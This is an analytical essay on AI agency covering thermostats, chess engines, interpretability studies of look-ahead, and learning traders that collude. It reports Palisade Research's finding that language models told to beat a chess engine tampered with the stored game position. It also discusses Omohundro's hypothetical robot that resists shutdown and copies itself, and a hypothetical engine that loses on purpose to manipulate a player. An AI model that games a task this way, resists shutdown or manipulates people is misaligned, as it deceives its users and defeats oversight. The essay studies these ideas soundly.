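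This answers Searle's worry that minds would be everywhere, but it doesn't show that a thermostat believes anything. McCarthy's own standard for legitimacy is hard for a thermostat to meet. If a woman believes that the room is too cold, she may close a window, put on a sweater or complain, and she will probably say so if someone asks. If a thermostat "believes" it, we learn much less, only that it will switch the heater on. Searle's argument is no stronger, because he starts from the disputed verdict, and a good theory sometimes corrects what everyone thought was obvious, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish.

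McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) suggests why such disputes get stuck. It argues that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories. Beyond the range of those theories, which may be where thermostats fall, people have to improvise, and the ordinary understanding of the concept doesn't tell them how.

### What a thermostat's states are about

Dennett was willing to "go along with the gag" and give the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including some about the boiler. But he pointed out that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most, it can believe that something is too low, and that if it wants more of it, it should perform a certain operation. With a different sensor and output, the same control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train without any internal change.

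A thermostat's states are about a particular room only because someone connected it to that room. Dennett accepted that this gives the states a kind of meaning, but anyone could change that meaning by connecting the thermostat to something else.

Dennett then imagined engineers improving the device. They give it an eye that can recognize people huddling and shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to infer that a building in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. They also let it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives the device another way to reach a conclusion about the cold, or another use for one. It also makes the device harder to use for anything else, since the ability to choose fuel dealers and check weather stripping would be of little use on a train. Eventually,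 no one can imagine it doing anything but heating a building. At that point, Dennett said, it has beliefs about heat and about this room, although other interpretations are always possible in principle.

Dennett's behavioral test requires more of a system's internal workings than it first seems to, because no simple switch could do everything the improved device does. But his argument concerns what a system's states mean, not how the system chooses. Engineers could build much of the improved device from fixed rules such as "if the occupants are shivering, turn up the heat". Someone who thinks agents choose by comparing expected results could accept Dennett's account of meaning and still ask whether the device compares any.

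How a system's output connects to the world also matters. In an online discussion of agency, one participant imagined a web page where a user types in a thermostat's reading and the page displays whether the heater should be on. The page would do the same computation as the thermostat, but it would no longer seem like an agent. The example illustrates Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents.

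Suppose the user checks the page every minute and always follows it. The room stays between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, as it would with the thermostat. So the whole loop, including the sensor, rule, switch and heater, keeps the room warm, and a person can replace one of these parts. Saying that the control unit has the goal of warming the room credits one part with what the whole loop does.

### A heater that cools the room

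The same control unit would suit a room, a tank or a train because it depends on only one fact about the world, that switching on raises the reading. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if that fact changed. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the temperature fell to 19.5 °C. The room would then get colder and the reading would never climb to the 20.5 °C needed to switch the device off, so doing nothing would have been better.

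The test proposed by Kenton and colleagues requires that the system be aware of the change. When the heater cools the room instead of warming it, the thermostat receives evidence of this through its normal input, because the temperature reading falls for as long as the heater is on. Its failure to adapt therefore can't be explained by a lack of evidence. The thermostat has no process that could use this evidence to change its rule, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent by itself. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled.

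The first half of this verdict gives a clear answer about the device on the wall, but the second half, which includes the device's makers, tells us little about thermostats in particular. Toolmakers would have made hammers differently if nails were different, so a hammer also passes the test when its makers are included. So does a rock that blocks a pipe, if a plumber picked it for its size. These examples show only that designers and plumbers are agents, which nobody doubted. Including the makers is more useful for explaining where a device's apparent purpose came from or predicting how next year's model will differ. It shifts the question from the device to its makers, but that is appropriate for an ordinary thermostat, because the makers are the ones who adapt.

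Kenton and colleagues see another advantage in asking whether a system adapts, because the question has a definite answer even for a system with only two possible actions. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of descriptions left the thermostat a borderline case. Its rule for choosing between two actions is already so short that adding a goal can't make the description any shorter.

McCarthy's stuck valve was a milder version of the same problem. Hot water kept flowing after the controls signaled it to stop. His household turned the whole system off until the house had cooled, then let both floors warm up together. The heating system could physically have done the same, but it could not detect that its action had failed. McCarthy wanted a system that would know whether its actions had worked, report failures and adapt to them.

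### From a metal strip to a simulation

Engineers can improve a thermostat in several ways, and different improvements affect its results on different tests for agency. Suppose it is 0 °C outside, the room loses a tenth of the temperature difference between inside and outside every hour, and the heater at full power adds 4 degrees an hour.

A thermostat with a metal strip keeps this room between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. A proportional controller adjusts the heater's power to the size of the shortfall, for example by giving half of full power for each degree below 20. The room settles at the temperature T where the heat supplied equals the heat lost:

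4 × 0.5 × (20 − T) = 0.1 × T

This gives a T of about 19 °C. The room never reaches 20 °C, because the heater would be off at that temperature. When it is 10 °C outside, the room settles at about 19.5 °C. The householder can correct this by turning the dial up a little, but anyone who predicts the room's temperature by assuming that the controller's goal is 20 °C will be wrong by up to a degree, while the formula is accurate. Assigning a goal therefore explains this controller's behaviour slightly less well than it explains the cruder strip's.

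A third controller learns a schedule. If the owner turns the dial up to 20 at about 7 every morning and down at 11 every night, the device starts making these changes itself after a week or two. If the family starts getting up at 6, the device soon shifts to 6. "It wants the house warm when people are up" predicts this shift, but "it copies recent settings" is just as short and predicts it just as well.

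This controller does learn, but only from how the family sets the dial. If someone fits a weaker heater, the family may find the house cold at breakfast and start turning the dial up earlier, and the device will copy them. It adapts to the heater only because the family noticed the problem. This fails if the new heater cools the house, because the family turns the dial up when they are cold and the device learns to run the heater more, which makes them colder.

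A predictive controller simulates temperatures before it acts. Suppose the room is at 16 °C at 5 a.m. and the family wants it at 20 °C by 7. The controller uses the two figures above, a loss of a tenth per hour and a gain of 4 degrees, to calculate the temperature each heating plan would produce. It gives each plan 1 point per hour of heating and 2 points per degree below 20 °C at 7, then chooses the plan with the lowest total.

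| From 5 to 6 | From 6 to 7 | Temperature at 7 | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Heat | 20.6 °C | 2.0 |
| Off | Heat | 17.0 °C | 7.1 |
| Heat | Off | 16.6 °C | 7.9 |
| Off | Off | 13.0 °C | 14.1 |

The thermostat heats for both hours. On a milder night, with 12 °C outside and the room at 17, it would wait until 6, since one hour of heating would bring the room to just over 20. Attributing a goal to the thermostat is clearly helpful here. If we say it wants the room warm by 7 without wasting fuel, we can predict when it will start in any weather, without needing a very long list of starting times for every combination of temperatures.

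This controller searches, so it is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but searching won't help it with the altered heater unless it also updates its figure of +4 degrees an hour. If the figure is fixed, the controller will go on predicting 20.6 °C while the room falls toward 5 °C. If it recalculates the figure from recent readings, +4 becomes −4, so it leaves the device off and the room is at 13 °C at 7 o'clock instead of about 5 °C.

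A device can also adapt without searching. An engineer could add one rule to the simple thermostat so that, if the reading falls during the first ten minutes after it switches the heater on, it swaps "on" and "off" from then on. The thermostat would then cope with a heater that cools the room, without simulating anything.

| Controller | Do goals predict it better than a short rule? | Does it adapt if the heater cools? | Does it compare simulated results? |
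|---|---|---|---|
| Metal strip | No | No | No |
| Proportional | No | No | No |
| Learns a schedule | Hardly | No | No |
| Strip with the swapping rule | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Predictive, with fixed figures | Yes | No | Yes |
| Predictive, with updated figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In normal use, a visitor would struggle to tell these controllers apart by how warm the house felt. A design-intent test doesn't distinguish them either, since all six were designed to serve the household.

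Several researchers would put the boundary of agency near the bottom of the table. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) excludes the ordinary thermostat because it only reacts and can't evaluate alternatives. Adlam and colleagues require an agent to build its own model of the world. They acknowledge that some AI researchers count thermostats as agents, but don't try to explain what makes a thermostat or a cell agent-like in that broad, metaphorical sense. The predictive controller with updated figures comes close to building its own model, whereas the one with fixed figures received its model from an engineer.

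### A delegated system

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, puts the thermostat in a separate category. His framework is meant mainly for personal AI assistants. It requires an agent to have at least some degree of lasting intentions, perception of its situation, appraisal of what matters, choice within constraints, and feedback that can change its behavior. The temperature on the dial serves as a minimal mandate, an authorization that someone gives and can take back. The thermostat gets partial credit for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching, although no outcome changes what it does next time.

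A thermostat fails Ferreira's appraisal requirement, under which a system must evaluate its current input in light of something more, such as a memory, a model or the expected consequences of an action. The system must also weigh how much the situation matters instead of applying a fixed rule. A thermostat only compares a reading with a threshold, so Ferreira calls it a "delegated system", one that operates under someone's mandate without being an agent.

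This category helps separate whether a system works for someone from whether it is an agent, two questions that the word "tool" tends to merge. Ferreira calls an agent that works for someone a delegated agent. The predictive controller is a plausible example, since it uses a model of the house and weighs cold against fuel. The proportional controller responds to the size of the shortfall but uses only the current reading and the dial. The schedule learner uses its memory, but only to choose the threshold. How the last two are classified depends on how strictly one reads "weigh" and "in light of". Ferreira recommends flagging cases where a single borderline score decides the result.

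### The steam engine governor

The case for ascribing beliefs to thermostats depends on how well the description fits. The Watt governor, an older device that controls the speed of a steam engine, shows how easy it is to produce a description that fits. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two heavy balls hanging from it on hinged arms. When the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage starts to close the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

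In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without representation, to argue against the idea that minds work like digital computers. The governor's arms and the engine act on each other continuously, and the governor doesn't measure the engine's speed, store a number and calculate how far to move the valve.

William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, where he treats a representation as something that stands in for a thing outside the system. By that standard, the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. At a steady speed the two are related by

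(spindle speed)² = g / (l × cos ψ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and ψ is their angle from the vertical. With 20 cm arms, an angle of 45 degrees means about 80 turns a minute and 60 degrees means about 95, so an observer could read the speed from the angle. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people resist Bechtel's conclusion because the parts of the governor work by pushing on one another, whereas a representation is normally useful for the information it carries.

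Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, went much further and described the governor as if it were making inferences. They used active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a system reduces the error in its predictions both by revising its estimates and by acting on the world. They gave the governor this model of its engine:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

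Here ψ is the angle that the governor "observes", x is the hidden state of the engine that produces it, and x′ is the rate at which x changes. The target angle is ψ₀, z and w are uncertainties, and α is how quickly the engine should return to the target. Baltieri and colleagues then assumed that α is very large. The governor's estimate of x now goes straight to ψ₀, whatever the real angle is. In effect, it "believes" that the arms are where they should be and acts to make this true. After the researchers had also chosen suitable values for three other quantities, the governor's action changed at the rate

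−sin ψ₀ × (k/I) × (ψ − ψ₀)

where k is a constant of the engine and I measures how hard its flywheel is to speed up or slow down. This is exactly the standard engineering equation for how the engine's speed changes near its steady state.

The description in terms of beliefs therefore fits perfectly, but it predicts nothing that the engineering equation didn't already predict. Baltieri and colleagues point out that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and say that it controls what it observes of the governor. They call it a category mistake to look for the model inside the governor, because the uncertainties and the size of α belong to the observer's analysis. Similarly, Coulomb's law, the formula for the force between electric charges, doesn't imply that an electron calculates its distance from other electrons.

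A centrifugal governor, which is little more than a pair of spinning balls, can also be described as having beliefs, so being able to describe a thermostat this way is no evidence that it believes anything. *A Matter of Time* (2026) raises a similar objection to defining agents as systems that return to a preferred state. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all behave in stable or recurrent ways, so an observer can find a preferred state in any of them. The objection doesn't defeat Dennett's view, because he required that attributing goals to a system improve on what observers could already predict. Attributing beliefs to the governor doesn't improve the predictions of anyone who has the engineering equation for it.

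### What would settle the question

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between being a model and having one. From an observer's perspective, the governor can be a model of its engine. Saying that a system has a model is a stronger claim. One justification for it is that it leads to testable predictions that people wouldn't have made otherwise.

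Such predictions are easy to make for a sealed controller that also receives the weather forecast and the price of fuel. An experimenter could hold the room's temperature steady and send the controller a forecast of a freezing night. If it starts heating earlier than usual, it is using information about what the room will be like later. She could double the fuel price it receives and see whether it lets the room get a little colder, which would suggest that it weighs warmth against cost. She could also make the heater cool the room and see how long the controller takes to change its behavior. She would need many such tests, since a few fixed rules could produce any one of these responses.

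We know from how an ordinary thermostat works that it would fail all of these tests. Crediting it with expectations yields no new correct predictions, so it is not an agent in the sense that requires choosing by expected results. List reaches the same conclusion by comparing explanations. On Dennett's view, the thermostat is still a degenerate case of an agent.

McCarthy and Searle could agree on the result of every one of these experiments and still disagree about the word "belief". Which of them is right depends on whether a theory of belief works better when it includes the simplest cases, as arithmetic works better with 0 and 1. Even if McCarthy is right, such words don't support the same inferences about a thermostat as about a person. A thermostat that "wants" a warm room will not look for another way to heat it when the valve sticks, or try to stop someone from switching it off.

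## Whether a chess engine that acts only on a board has goals

Unlike a thermostat, a chess engine can work around an obstacle. If the opponent blocks one attack, the engine searches again and usually finds another. But it does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off or knocking over the pieces. Some think that planning toward an end is enough for having a goal, while others think that a system has a goal only if it pursues the end by any means available, on the board or off it. Both sides accept that we can predict the engine's moves by attributing goals to it, and List based his verdict about simple chess computers on this point.

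### What the engine ignores

*The Problem*, an introduction to the danger of human extinction from AI, appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2025. It is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticized in 2012, when it was still the Singularity Institute. *The Problem* uses Stockfish as its main example of goal-oriented behavior. MIRI uses "goal-oriented" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has anything like desires or emotions. Stockfish doesn't drop its goal or go easy on a weak player, whatever the opponent does, and it changes its plan at once if an obstacle appears.

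A forum post written in response, *Chess bots do not have goals*, accepts that an engine optimizes for winning, or something close to it, when it chooses among legal moves. Its author denies that the engine is "trying to win", because it ignores much that would matter to a player who was trying to win. After training, it receives no reward for winning. It doesn't register that successive positions come from the same game. If the opponent makes an illegal move, it neither claims victory nor cheats in return. It doesn't set traps for weaker players or look for more games. The author thinks more training wouldn't change this, since training never rewarded such behavior.

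Some of these observations are weak evidence. An engine built to Shannon's 1950 design never receives a reward, but it still searches for winning moves. The claim about successive positions is wrong for some well-known engines. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, so an engine that ignored earlier positions could let a won game end in a draw. The standard network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, takes in past positions for this sort of reason. However, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used a version they had adapted to work without them.

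The engine's failure to cheat isn't evidence for or against its having goals. Like AlphaZero, Leela rules out illegal moves before choosing a move, so it couldn't cheat even if cheating would serve a goal it had.

The lack of traps reflects what an engine assumes about its opponent. Suppose it can take a certain draw or set a trap that wins if the opponent misses it and loses otherwise. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Minimax assumes the best reply, so it values the trap at 0 and takes the draw. A program that expected this opponent to miss the trap 70 percent of the time would value it differently:

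0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Suppose two chess engines both aim for the best result, but only one has a model of a fallible opponent. That engine would set a trap. Developers have already taken a step toward such an engine with a version of Leela that starts without its queen against human players.

The engine's indifference to future games, and to anything that happens around the board, is much better evidence. According to the post, the engine is indifferent because many different goals lead to the same legal moves. All the goals in the table would make an engine play the winning move in a winning position, but they would lead to different actions in a system that could also act off the board.

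| Possible goal | What it would recommend off the board |
|---|---|
| Reach checkmate in the position it has stored | Nothing |
| Win the game it is playing | Stop people from overturning the board |
| Win as large a share of its games as possible | Play only weak opponents |
| Win as many games as possible | Look for more games |

Training on legal moves alone gives no reason to favor the last three goals over the first. The author adds that any part of the network that dealt with the outside world would waste computing power, because it wouldn't improve the moves.

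Reaching checkmate on the board is still a goal, and it describes a searching engine well. The engine compares positions, none of which contains a table, an opponent or an off switch. Overturning the board doesn't lower any of its scores, so letting the pieces fall is consistent with that goal. The post gives a good reason not to say that the engine wants to win as a person does, but it doesn't show that the engine has no goal.

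"By any means available" is also too strict a requirement if taken literally. A grandmaster may badly want a title and still refuse to poison her rival. The comparison is imperfect, because she knows poison would work and rejects it, whereas the engine never considers it. A fairer requirement would be that a system use the means it can recognize and carry out, unless it has a reason not to. A chess engine meets that requirement, within the limits of its search, because the only means it can recognize are moves.

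### A small set of outputs

A MIRI staff member who had worked on *The Problem* replied to the post that chess systems are safe because they have a very small action space, not because they lack goals. The safety of such a system is easy to check because someone can list every possible output in advance and ask whether any could kill people. Leela's network, for example, scores 4,096 combinations of a starting square and a target square, and none of them is dangerous. Nobody can do the same for a general AI system because it has far too many possible outputs.

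According to the post, many people, including Yudkowsky, expected even a chess bot to become dangerous with enough optimization. The staff member had never heard anyone express this belief. They remembered the chess example as a response to two common objections, that AI will never outperform people at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue goals reliably over long periods.

The author then argued that the breadth of a system's training matters more than the number of its outputs. A language model can produce almost any text, but the author thought training one to play chess would make it good at chess without making it want to win. The author also complained that *The Problem* uses the word "goal" some 80 times without defining it, and proposed calling a system goal-oriented if its utility function has a simple description. "Trying to win" describes the engine's moves well, but it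 also predicts many actions that the engine never takes.

But this definition doesn't support the post's title. "It picks moves that lead toward checkmate" is also a simple description, and it fits both what the engine does on the board and what it fails to do elsewhere. The author partly concedes this by allowing that the engine's goal may just be very different from plain winning.

The staff member's argument depends less on the number of outputs than on what they can affect. A machine with only two outputs would be dangerous if one of them launched a missile. A short list makes such an output easy to notice, but doesn't make the machine safe. The effects of sequences of outputs matter too. There are far too many possible chess games to check, but they all only rearrange pieces. A language model also picks each word or part of a word from a fixed list, but the resulting sequences can include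 working computer code.

### Wanting in the behaviorist sense

In 2023 Nate Soares, also of MIRI, defined wanting without making any claim about a system's inner states. An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

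Soares argued that wanting of this kind and success at long, difficult tasks are more or less the same thing. A system that changed targets at every obstacle would rarely finish anything. He thought chess programs showed a limited form of wanting, because they steer the board toward checkmate however the opponent plays. He added that an AI may end up wanting something other than what its developers trained it to achieve.

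A commenter objected that a chess program does nothing if someone flips over the board, swaps pieces mid-game or refuses to move its pieces for it. This seemed to leave Soares with a dilemma. If the program wants to win in his sense, knowing that an AI wants something doesn't help us predict how it will behave in the real world. If it doesn't, an AI can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

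Another participant answered that the program wants to win only within the space in which it operates. This is the best reply, but it concedes part of the objection. A claim that a system persists despite obstacles is incomplete unless it specifies which obstacles. A chess program overcomes only its opponent's moves, so its persistence is no evidence of how an AI would respond to a person who interfered with it.

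Soares's main argument still holds because it doesn't depend on chess. An AI that could complete a large engineering project would have to cope with late deliveries, broken parts and changes in the weather, so its persistence would have to extend to the real world. This doesn't show that it would treat its users as obstacles, because an AI that solved every technical problem but stopped whenever its users told it to could still finish most projects.

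A wider choice of actions can change the best way to achieve a goal. One participant in the discussion imagined putting a knowledgeable general-purpose AI under extreme pressure never to lose at chess, and suggested that it might start to act on the world outside the game. Another pointed out that the easiest way never to lose is never to play. An ordinary engine can't refuse to play, because it has to answer every request with a move.

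### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro opened his 2008 paper on the "basic drives" of AI systems with the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that, unless its designers took special care, such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things because they would help it play chess, not out of malice.

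The argument works only if the robot has several abilities that chess engines lack. Suppose its utility is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win nine of its next ten. If its owner switches it off now, it will win none of them. If the robot can foresee the shutdown and prevent it, doing so raises its expected utility by nine.

The conclusion no longer follows if we change any part of this description. If the robot's goal covers only the current game, it has no reason to resist being switched off once that game is over. If its model of the world contains only pieces and squares, it doesn't consider losing power as a possible outcome. If it can only output chess moves, it can't do anything about the switch. To copy itself, it would also have to know that it is a program and how to break into other computers.

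Omohundro wrote about "sufficiently advanced" systems. If this means systems with the abilities just described, chess engines don't test his argument. His chess-playing robot is a confusing example because "chess-playing" brings to mind a machine with none of these abilities. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, instead summarizes his paper as a claim about AI of the kind that already exists. If that is what he meant, chess engines are a counterexample, because they have become far stronger since 2008 without showing any of the drives he described.

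In an online discussion of Omohundro's argument, one participant noted that no chess or Go program had ever tried to shut down other programs on its computer to free up resources. Another replied that a program like AlphaZero might learn to do this by accident. Tree search can use a lot of memory, and when a computer runs out, its operating system may shut down other programs to free memory. The program could then examine more positions and play better. If this happened often enough during training, it might push the network toward searches that use a lot of memory early in the game.

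This case is hypothetical and requires the programmer to forget to limit the program's memory. The participant who proposed it also admitted that AlphaZero's network might be unable to detect the benefit. But the case shows that a program has effects beyond its official outputs, since every computation uses memory, time and electricity. A list of legal moves therefore doesn't cover everything an engine can affect.

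The engine's use of memory wouldn't show that it had a goal concerning other programs. Nothing in the engine would represent those programs, and it would go on using memory in the same way if they no longer existed, at least until further training changed how it used memory. Kenton and colleagues would attribute the adaptation to the training process, as they attribute the thermostat's to its designers.

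### Strong play without explicit search

So far, the case for saying that an engine has a goal has relied on its search, but some programs play very well without searching. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes one. The researchers took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these 15.3 billion estimates.

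Their program uses the network to rate each legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without examining any replies. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 percent for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds a move. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have been using the network as the kind of dictionary Shannon imagined.

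Mechanistic tests give no clear answer for this program. It compares about 30 possible moves by their expected results, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer could cover a comparison that simple. But those expected results are Stockfish's evaluations, compressed into a network, and the program never calculates what would happen after a move. If someone reversed the winning rule, it would keep playing to win under the old one, like the program with the table in Shah's example.

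Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version to name Stockfish's preferred move directly, without rating the alternatives. With a small network of 9 million parameters, this version solved 65.7 percent of puzzles, compared with 83.3 percent for the version that rates moves. Much of the gap seems to arise because more training data was available for rating moves. The version that names a move does not explicitly compare moves. Under a strict mechanistic test, only the version that rates moves might therefore count as an agent, although both were trained to imitate Stockfish.

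The program's goal doesn't include winning quickly, because it sorts winning chances into 128 bands and puts every forced checkmate in the top one. In one game, a 9-million-parameter version had a checkmate in three moves but chose one in five, because it rated both as certain wins. It also has no record of its own earlier moves, so it may switch from one winning plan to another and eventually let the opponent escape with a draw. For games on Lichess, the researchers had Stockfish pick the move whenever the program gave each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99 percent and Stockfish agreed.

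MIRI describes Stockfish as pursuing its goal "consistently and relentlessly", but Ruoss and colleagues' program does not do so without the added check. We can predict most of the program's moves by assuming that it tries to win, but this fails in the positions where winning is easiest. Its wandering in those positions is also predictable if we assume instead that it picks moves Stockfish would rate highly.

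### Look-ahead inside a network

A program without explicit search might still have learned to search during training. Jenner and colleagues looked for learned search in Leela's network, which normally guides a tree search but can also play without one, at a Lichess rating of over 2600. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Choosing the knight move makes sense only if the player foresees the rook move.

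Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 layers. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network's preference for the right move dropped sharply, the original numbers for that square had contained information important to choosing that move.

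In the example, h4 should matter if the network looks ahead. Across all the puzzles, changing the square where White's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Changing the most influential other square, excluding the first move's square and the altered square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 percent to about 37 percent.

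The researchers also found a connection that passes information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first move. Setting this one number, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, to zero lowered a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to read the player's move after next from the network's internal numbers. The program was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the same method on a network with random parameters.

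This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. But Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play in unusually difficult positions, and they didn't test whether the network compares one line with another. That comparison is what matters to anyone who thinks an agent chooses among expected results.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested a chess network on 609 puzzles in which it was almost evenly divided between two good lines. Disrupting the later move in one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, as we would expect if it were weighing them. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although they grew fainter with distance. He could not tell for certain whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

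The network doesn't always act on what its look-ahead finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have made if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer, but the final layers replaced it. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was working as usual, and in 97 percent of cases the network's own estimate of the result was better for the correct move than for the one it played.

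Most of the correct moves sacrificed a piece, and the network usually replaced them with quieter ones. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to prefer safe play. When they shifted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong. They also ran the search that produces Leela's training data. On average, the search put 93.1 percent of its weight on the correct move, so training would have favored that move if these positions had come up.

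A mechanistic test therefore has to establish both that the system contains a planner and that the planner's results control what the system does. Adlam and colleagues require an agent to take the best action reliably, and Leela's network doesn't do this on these puzzles when it plays alone. The complete engine does better because its tree search finds the right move if it has enough time.

Researchers have found clearer evidence that a plan controls a network's moves in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network built without a model of the game or a search procedure. They found that it forms internal plans for moving boxes to the marked squares.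 When they altered a plan, the network's behavior changed to match.

This intervention is the most useful kind of evidence for a mechanistic test, because it shows that the plan guides the actions. It also shows that we can't classify a system just by reading its design, since the Sokoban player's specification includes no planner.

### Language models told to win

All of these programs pursue their goals within a game. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told language models to beat a strong chess engine and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine, for example by changing the stored position. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper in 37 percent of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 percent, although nobody had suggested it. Older models such as GPT-4o did so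 only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. In a revised version of the study, o3, a later OpenAI model, also tampered often.

According to *Chess bots do not have goals*, something that was really trying to win would treat the rules of chess as one obstacle among others, and a model that edits the stored position does so. *Chess bots do not have goals* also predicts that training a language model on chess wouldn't give it a desire to win. Palisade's experiment doesn't refute this, because the goal came from the instructions. But a model doesn't need to acquire that desire in chess training to behave this way. If it has learned to complete all kinds of tasks, it can apply the same skills to chess as soon as somebody asks it to win.

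The tampering rates also count against the view that a system has a goal only if it uses any means available to reach it. In most trials neither o1-preview nor R1 tried to tamper, but it would be strange to conclude that they had the goal of winning only in the trials where they cheated. In the other trials they may not have thought of cheating, or may have taken the instruction to mean winning by the rules.

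### Goal, subject matter and action space

The dispute over chess engines mixes three separate questions: whether a system has a goal, how much of the world the goal concerns, and how much of the world the system's outputs can affect. The table gives answers for four of the systems.

| System | Does it have a goal? | What the goal concerns | What its outputs can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Yes, because comparing positions determines its moves | Positions in the current game | The current game |
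| Ruoss and colleagues' program | Doubtful, because it only predicts Stockfish's ratings | The rating of its next move | The current game |
| Omohundro's robot | Yes, by assumption | All its future games, and so its own survival | Anything within reach of its body or a network |
| Language model in Palisade's experiment | Yes, while it follows the instruction | The game and the computer that runs it | Files and programs on that computer |

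Stockfish has a goal under each of the first two views of agency, because we can predict its moves from a goal and it selects them by search. The forum post's evidence shows how little of the world that goal concerns, which is relevant to the second question. The MIRI staff member's reply is relevant to the third. The post and the reply could both be right about what their evidence covers, but the post's title would still be wrong about Stockfish.

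The second and third questions can also have different answers for the same system. Imagine an engine that can output only legal moves but aims to win as many games as possible, and has a good model of its customer. He gives up after five games if he loses them all, but plays a hundred if the engine lets him win one in four. The engine would win 5 games by always playing its best and 75 by sometimes losing on purpose, so it will manipulate him using only chess moves. Someone who checked its list of outputs would find the same harmless moves that Stockfish makes.

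## Whether a trading algorithm that learns to collude is acting strategically

In Dou and colleagues' study, each learning trader chooses among only 15 order sizes, about half as many options as a chess engine has in a typical position. But an order moves the market price, and another trader may respond to the new price. The pairs that learned to collude did so by placing smaller orders than they would have if they were competing. If this is a strategy, no person chose it, and some would take that as a sign that the tool has become an agent.

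Whether the collusion is a strategy depends on why the trading algorithms hold back. Dou and colleagues found two very different reasons, which lead to almost the same profits.

### How a trader learns what an order is worth

The traders fill in their tables of estimated profits by Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning. After a trader places order x in situation s, it updates the entry for that order, Q(s, x), by this rule:

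new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

Here π is the profit from the round, s′ is the situation that follows, and max Q(s′, x′) is the highest entry in the row for that situation. The weight on new evidence, α, is 0.01 in the main simulations. The discount factor ρ, which makes later profits count for less, is 0.95.

Suppose an entry stands at 1,000. The trader places that order and earns 60, and the highest entry in the next row is 1,020. The new evidence is 60 + 0.95 × 1,020 = 1,029, so the entry rises to 1,000.29.

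The last term makes an order's entry depend on what happens later. If an order tends to lead to situations with low entries, its own entry falls, even if it made a good profit at the time. The program doesn't need any information about why those situations are bad. All other entries stay the same, so an order that the program has stopped placing keeps the value it had after its last trial.

### A market with two informed traders

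Dou and colleagues built their simulated market on a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. A new short-lived asset goes on sale in every round. The two learning traders know exactly what it is worth, as a hedge fund with very good private data might. Noise traders buy or sell at random. "Information-insensitive" investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk, buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above. A market maker sees only the combined orders of the learning traders and the noise traders, and sets a price that limits both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

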